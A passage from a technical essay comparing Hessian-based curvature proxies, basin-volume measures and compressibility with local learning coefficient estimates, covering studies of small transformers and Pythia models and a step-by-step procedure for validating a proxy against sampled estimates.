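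The trace was easier to set up than the LLC, which Wang and colleagues found needed careful tuning. Using fewer probes or less text made the trace noisier but otherwise changed it little. They also argue that agreement between the two measures is informative because errors in one are unlikely to recur in the other, since the trace uses second derivatives at a single point and the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points. This is a fair point about estimation errors, but it does not make the trace independent evidence about λ, because a sampler with a strong penalty measures little besides curvature.

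Wang and colleagues then applied both measures to single attention heads. They estimated each head's LLC by letting the sampler move only that head's weights, and computed its Hessian trace from second derivatives with respect to those weights alone. An automatic clustering of the LLC curves reproduced the types the researchers had assigned to the heads from their behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token.

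The Hessian traces distinguished the types of head less clearly than the LLC did. In the first layer, the two previous-token heads stood out for how long their traces plateaued, and a head that attends to the current token stood out for the size of its trace. In the second layer, one of the two induction heads had a trace much like those of the heads that memorise common sequences. Several curves had noisy plateaus where the LLC had clear peaks, and one head's trace had a second peak that could have been a real change or an artefact. When Wang and colleagues measured the traces on computer code instead of general text, the curves were noisier still and did not reflect most of the stage boundaries. They call that result inconclusive because some earlier runs with less compute had been cleaner.

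The Fisher trace had nearly the same shape as the Hessian trace, but with more noise. Part of the noise came from the method, which uses text generated by the model itself and so needs a new sample at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also used less data for the Fisher trace (30 samples and five probes) and did not pursue it further.

The Hessian rank gave the poorest results. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues approximated a step function by a polynomial of degree 100 and applied the polynomial to the Hessian, using a single random probe and three samples of text. One version counted curvatures above a fixed threshold of 500, and the other set the threshold at 7% of the largest curvature at each checkpoint. The fixed version barely changed early in training and later somewhat resembled the trace. The adaptive version had no recognisable pattern. Neither showed the stage boundaries,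 and Wang and colleagues doubt that they measured the rank accurately.

There are two reasons to share that doubt, both based on the settings. The first is that the rank was computed with a cut-off of 500. Hoogland and colleagues give a γ of 100 and an nβ of about 22 for this model, so c is about 5 by the quadratic formula. The cut-off is about a hundred times higher, so the rank left out most of the range of curvatures that contribute to the sampling estimate.

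The other problem is that the polynomial only approximates the step, and it has to do so over curvatures from −1,000 to 6,000. Most of the model's roughly three million parameters presumably have curvatures near zero, so an error of 0.001 at zero would add about 3,000 to the count. Such a large, nearly constant error would also explain why the rank varied so little in proportion to its size. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an accurate count with a lower threshold would follow the LLC.

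### Which way the trace moves late in training

In all four of these settings, the trace and the LLC estimate separate late in training. The trace falls in the image classifiers and rises in the regression transformer, the modular addition network and the language model.

The difference may arise because only the image classifiers can keep flattening the loss by growing more confident. Two of the other networks use a squared error, and the language model predicts text that stays partly unpredictable however long it trains. This explanation is a guess, since there are only four settings. Even so, the difference means that one cannot correct the late trace by assuming it is always too high or always too low.

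### Components of a billion-parameter model

No published experiment appears to compare a curvature proxy with the LLC estimate of a whole large language model. The closest is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). It cites earlier LLC studies of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and of a reward model with 9 billion, and notes that work at this scale had not separated the LLC estimate from the Fisher information.

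Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. They separately measured 144 components, the 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks in its 16 layers, on the task of predicting the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They chose this task because the correct algorithm is known, which let them identify the components that carry out the computation by intervening on the network, without using any geometry.

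Ji and colleagues define the loss as the divergence between the checkpoint's own predictions and those of the altered model. Every checkpoint is then an exact minimum of the loss, which removes the slope that distorts LLC estimates in mid-training. They also measure each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights it changes, which removes part of the trace's dependence on units.

They computed the Fisher spectrum for each component. Half of MacKay's N_eff, calculated from that spectrum, gives the quadratic part of the LLC estimate at every temperature without further sampling. To isolate the effect of higher-order terms, they evaluated the true divergence and its quadratic approximation on the same sampled parameters. The other comparisons lack this control, so a disagreement between a trace and an LLC estimate could come from the choice of summary, higher-order terms or sampling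 error.

At this scale, the usual sampler with standard localisation moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws depended almost entirely on the penalty rather than the loss. The quadratic formula then gives an estimate proportional to the trace. A standard LLC estimate for a model like this may therefore describe a region far from the checkpoint, or it may use a lot of computation just to obtain a trace. Ji and colleagues restricted their draws to a region in which the predictions stay the same, and they conclude that estimates from a sampler that leaves this region include quartic terms as well as curvature.

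They also compared the geometry with the effect of removing each component. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher trace followed changes in this effect with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, and the result held on a second set of inputs. Much of this correlation reflected a trend common to the whole model. The soft count at a low temperature was more informative about individual components. It followed changes in causal effect across the population of components, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. These correlations show that curvature is related to what a component does, but they don't measure how well curvature agrees with λ.

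The LLCs of individual components also do not add up to the LLC of the model. Weights in different components can compensate for one another, and measuring each component alone misses this redundancy, as does a diagonal approximation of the Hessian.

### Agreement by task

The table sorts the results by what a researcher might use a proxy for, because a proxy that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. N_eff has the best theoretical case for matching an LLC estimate, but the experiments on whole trained networks did not measure it. Muta and Imaizumi compared ordered curvatures with LLC estimates only at minima they had constructed by hand.

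| Task | Study | Proxy | Agreement or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering models | Saghir and colleagues, image classifiers | Trace | Agreement on two optimisers |
| Ordering components | Wang and colleagues, attention heads | Trace | Partial: separates some types of head, with noisy curves |
| Finding transitions | Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | Trace, largest eigenvalue | Failure on three of four boundaries |
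| Finding transitions | Wang and colleagues, small language model | Trace | Partial: shows two boundaries, does not separate the second and third stages |
| Finding transitions | Wang and colleagues, small language model | Fisher trace | Same shape as the Hessian trace, noisier |
| Finding transitions | Wang and colleagues, small language model | Approximate rank | Inconclusive |
| Finding transitions | *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | Trace | Agreement up to the end of grokking |
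| Following late training | All four settings above | Trace | Failure, in both directions |
| Absolute value, single components | Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Half of N_eff | Gives the quadratic part of the estimate, without quartic terms |
| Absolute value, whole network | None | None | Untested |

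## Testing a curvature proxy before relying on it

The published comparisons are too few and their results too mixed to show that any curvature proxy is reliable, so anyone who wants to use one needs to test it on their own network. The six-step procedure below uses anchors, which are checkpoints where the researcher both computes the proxy and runs the sampler. The early steps take little compute and can rule out a proxy before the researcher starts any long sampling runs.

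### Decide what the proxy is for

The first step is to decide whether the proxy has to estimate the LLC's value, order comparable models, or show when changes happen during training. To estimate the value, the proxy must be in the same units as the LLC, and only half the Hessian rank and half of N_eff are. To order models, it only has to rise when the LLC rises, so it can be wrong by a constant factor. To show timing, it has to turn at the same checkpoints as the LLC, and its size hardly matters.

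It also helps to write down whether the target is λ or the LLC estimate at a given γ and nβ, because N_eff can match the estimate closely where both are far below λ. The researcher should then fix the smallest difference in LLC that matters and how close in training time two turning points must be to count as the same. If the researcher makes these choices after seeing the results, it is easy to read almost any curve as a success.

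### Calibrate where λ is known

The second step is to try the proxy on deep linear networks, the largest models with known learning coefficients. Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives the smallest λ among all the minima of such a network. If the network has N weight matrices of size q × q and the target has rank k, the formula simplifies to

λ = ½k(2q − k) + (N + 1)(q − k)²/(4N) + a correction between 0 and N/16.

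When every weight matrix has the same rank as the target, λ takes this smallest value, and the first term is half the Hessian rank. The rest of λ comes from higher-order terms, which no curvature measure can detect. For ten 100 × 100 matrices and a target of rank 10, half the Hessian rank is 950, while λ is 3,177.5.

Lau and colleagues used this formula to check their sampler, so they had only a lower bound on λ at the minima they sampled. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) provides a benchmark in which the exact λ is known at every test point.

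The benchmark uses two kinds of test point. At special points, all the matrices have the target's rank, so Aoyagi's formula gives λ. At generic points, the matrices have randomly chosen ranks, and a program finds λ by solving a series of integer optimisation problems. The number of these problems grows quickly, so the generic tests stop at models with about 10,000 parameters, while the special ones reach 100 million.

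With two matrices, we can work out λ by hand. Suppose both are 10 × 10, with ranks a and b, and the target has rank 2. The counting argument from reduced-rank regression gives half the Hessian rank as

½(100 − (10 − a)(10 − b)).

Equally good minima with larger a or b, up to a + b = 12, lie arbitrarily close by. λ is the smallest value of the expression among the minima with a + b = 12.

| Ranks of the two matrices | λ | Half the Hessian rank |
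|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (special) | 42 | 18 |
| 6 and 6 | 42 | 42 |
| 7 and 2 | 42.5 | 38 |
| 10 and 2 | 50 | 50 |

Half the rank equals λ at the second and fourth minima, but it is less than half of λ at the special point, and it puts the second and third minima in the wrong order. Testing only at the second and fourth minima would therefore make it look exact, while testing only at special points would hide how well it works at ordinary minima. A proxy should be tested at both kinds of point, preferably within one architecture. If the test networks vary widely in size, the number of parameters alone will put most of them in the right order, so a good score is little evidence that the proxy works.

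The sampler needs the same test, because it will later serve as the reference. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers and found that each behaved differently at generic and special parameters. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic parameters but underestimated λ at special ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, overestimated λ at generic parameters, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. So if the proxy and the sampler disagree in this step, the sampler may be wrong, and comparing both with the known λ shows which one is.

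RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were the most reliable on large networks, where they worked over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step is too large, its estimates are orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value λ can take.

Deep linear networks are a limited test because their λ is always half the codimension of the set of minima, where codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, a single quartic direction such as w⁴ has λ = 1/4 rather than 1/2, but such directions never occur in deep linear networks.

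A small extra test for this case uses a regression model from Lau and colleagues, in which one parameter w blends two functions with weights w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. If the second function is the target, the minimum is at w = 0, where the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If the first is the target, the minimum is at w = 1 and λ is 1/2. Half the Hessian rank is 0 at w = 0 and 1/2 at w = 1, so it orders the two minima correctly but gives the wrong value at w = 0. A proxy that gives the wrong value here can still be useful for ordering models, but it should not be used in place of λ.

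### Rescale the layers

The third step checks whether the proxy depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, one can multiply one layer's weights and biases by α and divide the next layer's weights by α. In a transformer, one can multiply a head's query weights by α and divide its key weights by α, as long as no normalisation or bias intervenes. The outputs should match the original outputs up to rounding. A larger difference means the rescaling was not a true symmetry.

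λ is the same before and after, so any movement in the proxy is an error if λ is the target. In the two-parameter network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) raises the trace from 2 to 4.25. With a threshold of 0.1, half of N_eff rises only from 0.476 to 0.489.

The size of α should come from the training run. If the ratio between two layers' norms changes by a factor of four over training, rescaling with α = 2 produces a change of the same size. The proxy fails if this rescaling moves it by as much as the differences the researcher hopes to interpret. Correcting for weight size may fix a failed proxy, but the researcher then has to calibrate the corrected version again.

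The LLC estimate can change too, because γ penalises distance in the units of the weights, so the sampler is worth running on the rescaled network at least once. If the estimate changes as much as the proxy, it is also an unreliable reference for comparing checkpoints whose weights differ in scale.

### Compare the sampler with the eigenvalues

In the fourth step, the researcher picks a few anchors and, at each one, measures the Hessian spectrum and estimates the LLC. Some anchors should lie on both sides of a suspected transition, such as a sudden change in loss or behaviour, because a proxy that works on smooth stretches of training may fail at the transition. Others should be spread over the rest of the run, including the end.

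At each anchor, the sampler runs at several values of γ and β. The quadratic formula predicts that each estimate will be half of N_eff, computed from the eigenvalues with threshold c = γ/(nβ). If the estimates are consistently above this prediction, the sampler is probably reaching places where higher-order terms raise the loss. At the special point in the table, for example, the prediction cannot exceed 18, while estimates from a sampler that works well should approach 42 as n grows.

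The sweep also allows a test that needs no spectrum. For a quadratic loss at a minimum, the estimate depends only on the ratio γ/(nβ), so multiplying γ and nβ by the same number should leave it unchanged. The same scaling does change the estimate for the loss w⁴.

| nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | Estimate for w⁴ | Half of N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.86 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.226 | 0 |
| 1,086 | 100 | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0 |
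| 108,600 | 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.003 | 0 |

Before attributing an excess to higher-order terms, the researcher should repeat the run with a smaller step, since large steps also inflate the estimate. Lau and colleagues suggest monitoring the probability that an exact version of the sampler would accept each step, and keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their text advises a larger step when acceptance is too low, but their reasoning calls for a smaller one. They also warn that the estimate can be far too low if the loss is still rising slowly during sampling, so such a run could hide a real excess.

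A slope at the anchor lowers the LLC estimate and can also hide an excess. Changing the reference loss does not solve this. In Cai's image classifiers, the average estimate rose by 121 between epochs 40 and 100 with the checkpoint's own loss as the reference. It fell by 26 with the lowest loss on the sampler's path, and by 412 with the final checkpoint's loss. The same reference should therefore apply at every anchor, and a conclusion that depends on the choice of reference is too weak to validate a proxy.

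Ji and colleagues measured the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which removes the slope. But the result describes how tightly the weights determine the current predictions. This can differ from the complexity measured with the training loss, so the proxy must use the same divergence.

### Score the order and the transitions separately

The fifth step compares the proxy with the LLC estimates across all the anchors. To measure ordering, Hitchcock and Hoogland use the share of pairs that an estimator puts in the right order. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is twice this share minus one, so 90% of pairs in order corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. In their larger networks, the two adaptive samplers ordered pairs well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values, so a biased measure can pass a test of order.

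To test timing, the researcher lists the transitions in the LLC curve, then counts how many the proxy shows within the chosen window and how many it shows where the LLC has none. A high correlation cannot replace this count, as the following example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a researcher has ten anchors from one training run and treats every fall in the LLC as a transition.

| Anchor | LLC estimate (invented) | Trace (invented) |
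|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 300 |
| 2 | 45 | 610 |
| 3 | 38 | 540 |
| 4 | 60 | 800 |
| 5 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 95 | 1,150 |
| 7 | 84 | 1,210 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,330 |
| 9 | 115 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 130 | 1,640 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the trace and the LLC is 0.99, and the trace puts 44 of the 45 pairs in the right order. But the LLC falls at two transitions, and the trace misses one of them, the drop from 95 to 84. The rank correlation is high because both measures grow during training, and a brief fall changes the order of few pairs. Even the Pearson correlation between their changes from one anchor to the next is 0.87.

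The missed fall matters only if it is larger than the sampling noise. Suppose the researcher ran four chains at each anchor, and the estimates at each anchor have a standard deviation of 3. Each average then has a standard error of 1.5, and the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 2.1. The fall of 11 is more than five times as large, so noise is an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation were 12, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5, and the researcher could not tell whether the trace had missed anything.

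To estimate the uncertainty of the correlation, the researcher can resample the existing chains at each anchor, recompute the averages and the correlation, and repeat this a thousand times. The range of the resulting correlations reflects only sampling noise, not the bias shared by chains with the same settings. Testing whether the agreement holds for other training runs requires runs with different random seeds.

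In the example, the next step depends on the spectra at anchors 6 and 7. If half of N_eff falls by about 11, the Hessian contains the change but the trace does not reflect it, so N_eff may be a better proxy. If half of N_eff stays level and the slope is negligible at both anchors, the fall probably comes from higher-order terms, in which case no other summary of the Hessian would help.

### Use the proxy between anchors

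A proxy that passes can estimate the LLC between anchors. Outside their range, no sampled values are available to check it, and the late divergence between the trace and the LLC shows that extrapolation can be badly wrong. Interpolation can be tested by leaving out one anchor at a time, predicting its LLC from the proxy and the neighbouring anchors, and comparing the prediction with the sampled value. If the error is larger than the smallest difference that matters, that stretch of training needs more anchors.

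Validating the proxy takes a lot of compute. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints, an LLC estimate takes 12,000 gradients and a trace takes 300. Sampling every checkpoint would take 1.2 million gradients, eight times the 150,000 needed for ten anchors and 100 traces. But running nine settings of γ and β at four of the anchors adds 384,000, which brings the total to 534,000, a little under half of what full sampling takes. The proxy is mainly useful for repeat runs with new random seeds, where three anchors may be enough to check it and the total falls to 66,000.

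A new architecture, dataset or optimiser requires new anchors, because each can change the relationship between curvature and the LLC. New anchors are also advisable for the same reason when the weight decay or learning-rate schedule changes partway through a run.

### Measuring the volume of the basin directly

If no Hessian measure passes, some alternatives still take less compute than full sampling. One is to measure the size of the region around the trained network directly, as Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose propose in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They include a nearby network in the region if its predictions diverge from the original network's by less than a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats, and the same holds for every network on the straight line between the two.

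The method picks a random direction and searches for the distance R at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. With d parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of R^d over all directions. In high dimensions this average depends almost entirely on rare directions in which R is very large, and a random sample misses them. For a region with 1,000 axes, half of length 1 and half of length 0.1, a typical random direction gives a volume too small by a factor of more than 10³⁵⁰.

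To find longer directions, Scherlis and Belrose use curvature to choose flat directions more often, then correct the average for this preference. The corrected average is still unbiased and is very unlikely to be a large overestimate, so when two versions of the method give different volumes for the same network, the larger is probably more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose tested several versions on a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters. Surprisingly, using the full Hessian of the divergence hardly increased the estimate. Its diagonal alone worked much better, and so did the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. They suggest that the flattest directions at the centre may not align exactly with the longest directions of the region, but they could not explain why the diagonal helps so much.

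They also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one with an extra penalty that made it perform badly on held-out images. This network's region was larger than the ordinary network's for much of training, but smaller by the end, as one would expect if poor generalisation goes with higher complexity. In Pythia-31M, a small language model, the estimated volume dropped rapidly early in training and then shrank smoothly.

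These tests support using the method to compare networks, but the method does not measure λ. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia-31M, the volume scaled with an exponent close to d/2, the value for a regular model. They attribute this to measuring divergence instead of training loss, or to the Gaussian weighting that keeps the volume finite.

The straight-line search alone could also produce this exponent. For the loss w₁², with w₂ free, the area within a fixed disc where the loss is below ε shrinks as ε^(1/2). But along any line that does not point exactly in the w₂ direction, the distance at which the loss reaches ε eventually shrinks as ε^(1/2), so the average of its square shrinks as ε. A finite set of random lines therefore gives an exponent of 1, although λ is 1/2. Straight lines also miss parts of a curved valley, and nobody knows how close the estimates are to the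 true volumes. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a series of Langevin sampling runs at different temperatures as a slower check.

### Measuring how far a network compresses

Compression offers a substitute that needs no derivatives at all. A network whose weights tolerate coarse rounding needs fewer bits to describe, so it is simpler in this sense. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this idea with λ through two-part codes, which first describe a model and then describe the data with its help. They prove that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, some code of this kind needs only

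λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

more than a code based on the true distribution. These are the complexity terms of the free energy.

The proof does not cover practical compression, so they add a less formal argument. Rounding to a grid of spacing s divides parameter space into cells of volume s^d. If a cell has to be no larger than the region with excess loss below ε, then s^d is about ε^λ, and each weight needs roughly

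(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

At a fixed tolerance, the number of bits per weight therefore grows linearly with λ.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and compared its number of levels with the LLC estimate. A straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.98 over a large part of training, though they left some checkpoints out of the fit. (The formula predicts a straight line for bits, which are the logarithm of the number of levels, but the results describe the number of levels itself as linear. Both can hold approximately only over a limited range.)

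This is useful evidence that LLC estimates in large language models reflect something real, since rounding doesn't use a sampler. It is weaker evidence that compression can replace the LLC, because both measures rise during training in these models and could fit closely even if one of them missed a transition, as in the invented example.

The volume argument also has a gap, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of the region. For the loss w₁², with w₂ free, the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But an even grid needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits to be fine enough for w₁, and it uses the same number on w₂, where a better code would use almost none.

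At a small tolerance, rounding to evenly spaced levels measures the trace, because the rise in loss is proportional to s²Tr(H). The number of levels needed therefore grows as the square root of the trace. A tolerance of 0.5 is large for a language model, since it raises the perplexity by about 65%, and the quadratic approximation may fail well before then. The close fit with the LLC is therefore an empirical result at this tolerance, although Urdshals and colleagues report similar results at several others.

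Compression and basin volume can be tested with the same procedure as a curvature proxy. The rescaling step is especially important for compression, because multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α changes the rounding error when both layers are rounded to the same grid. The calibration for basin volume should include deep linear networks at several cutoffs, to check whether the exponent stays at d/2 where λ is known to be smaller.
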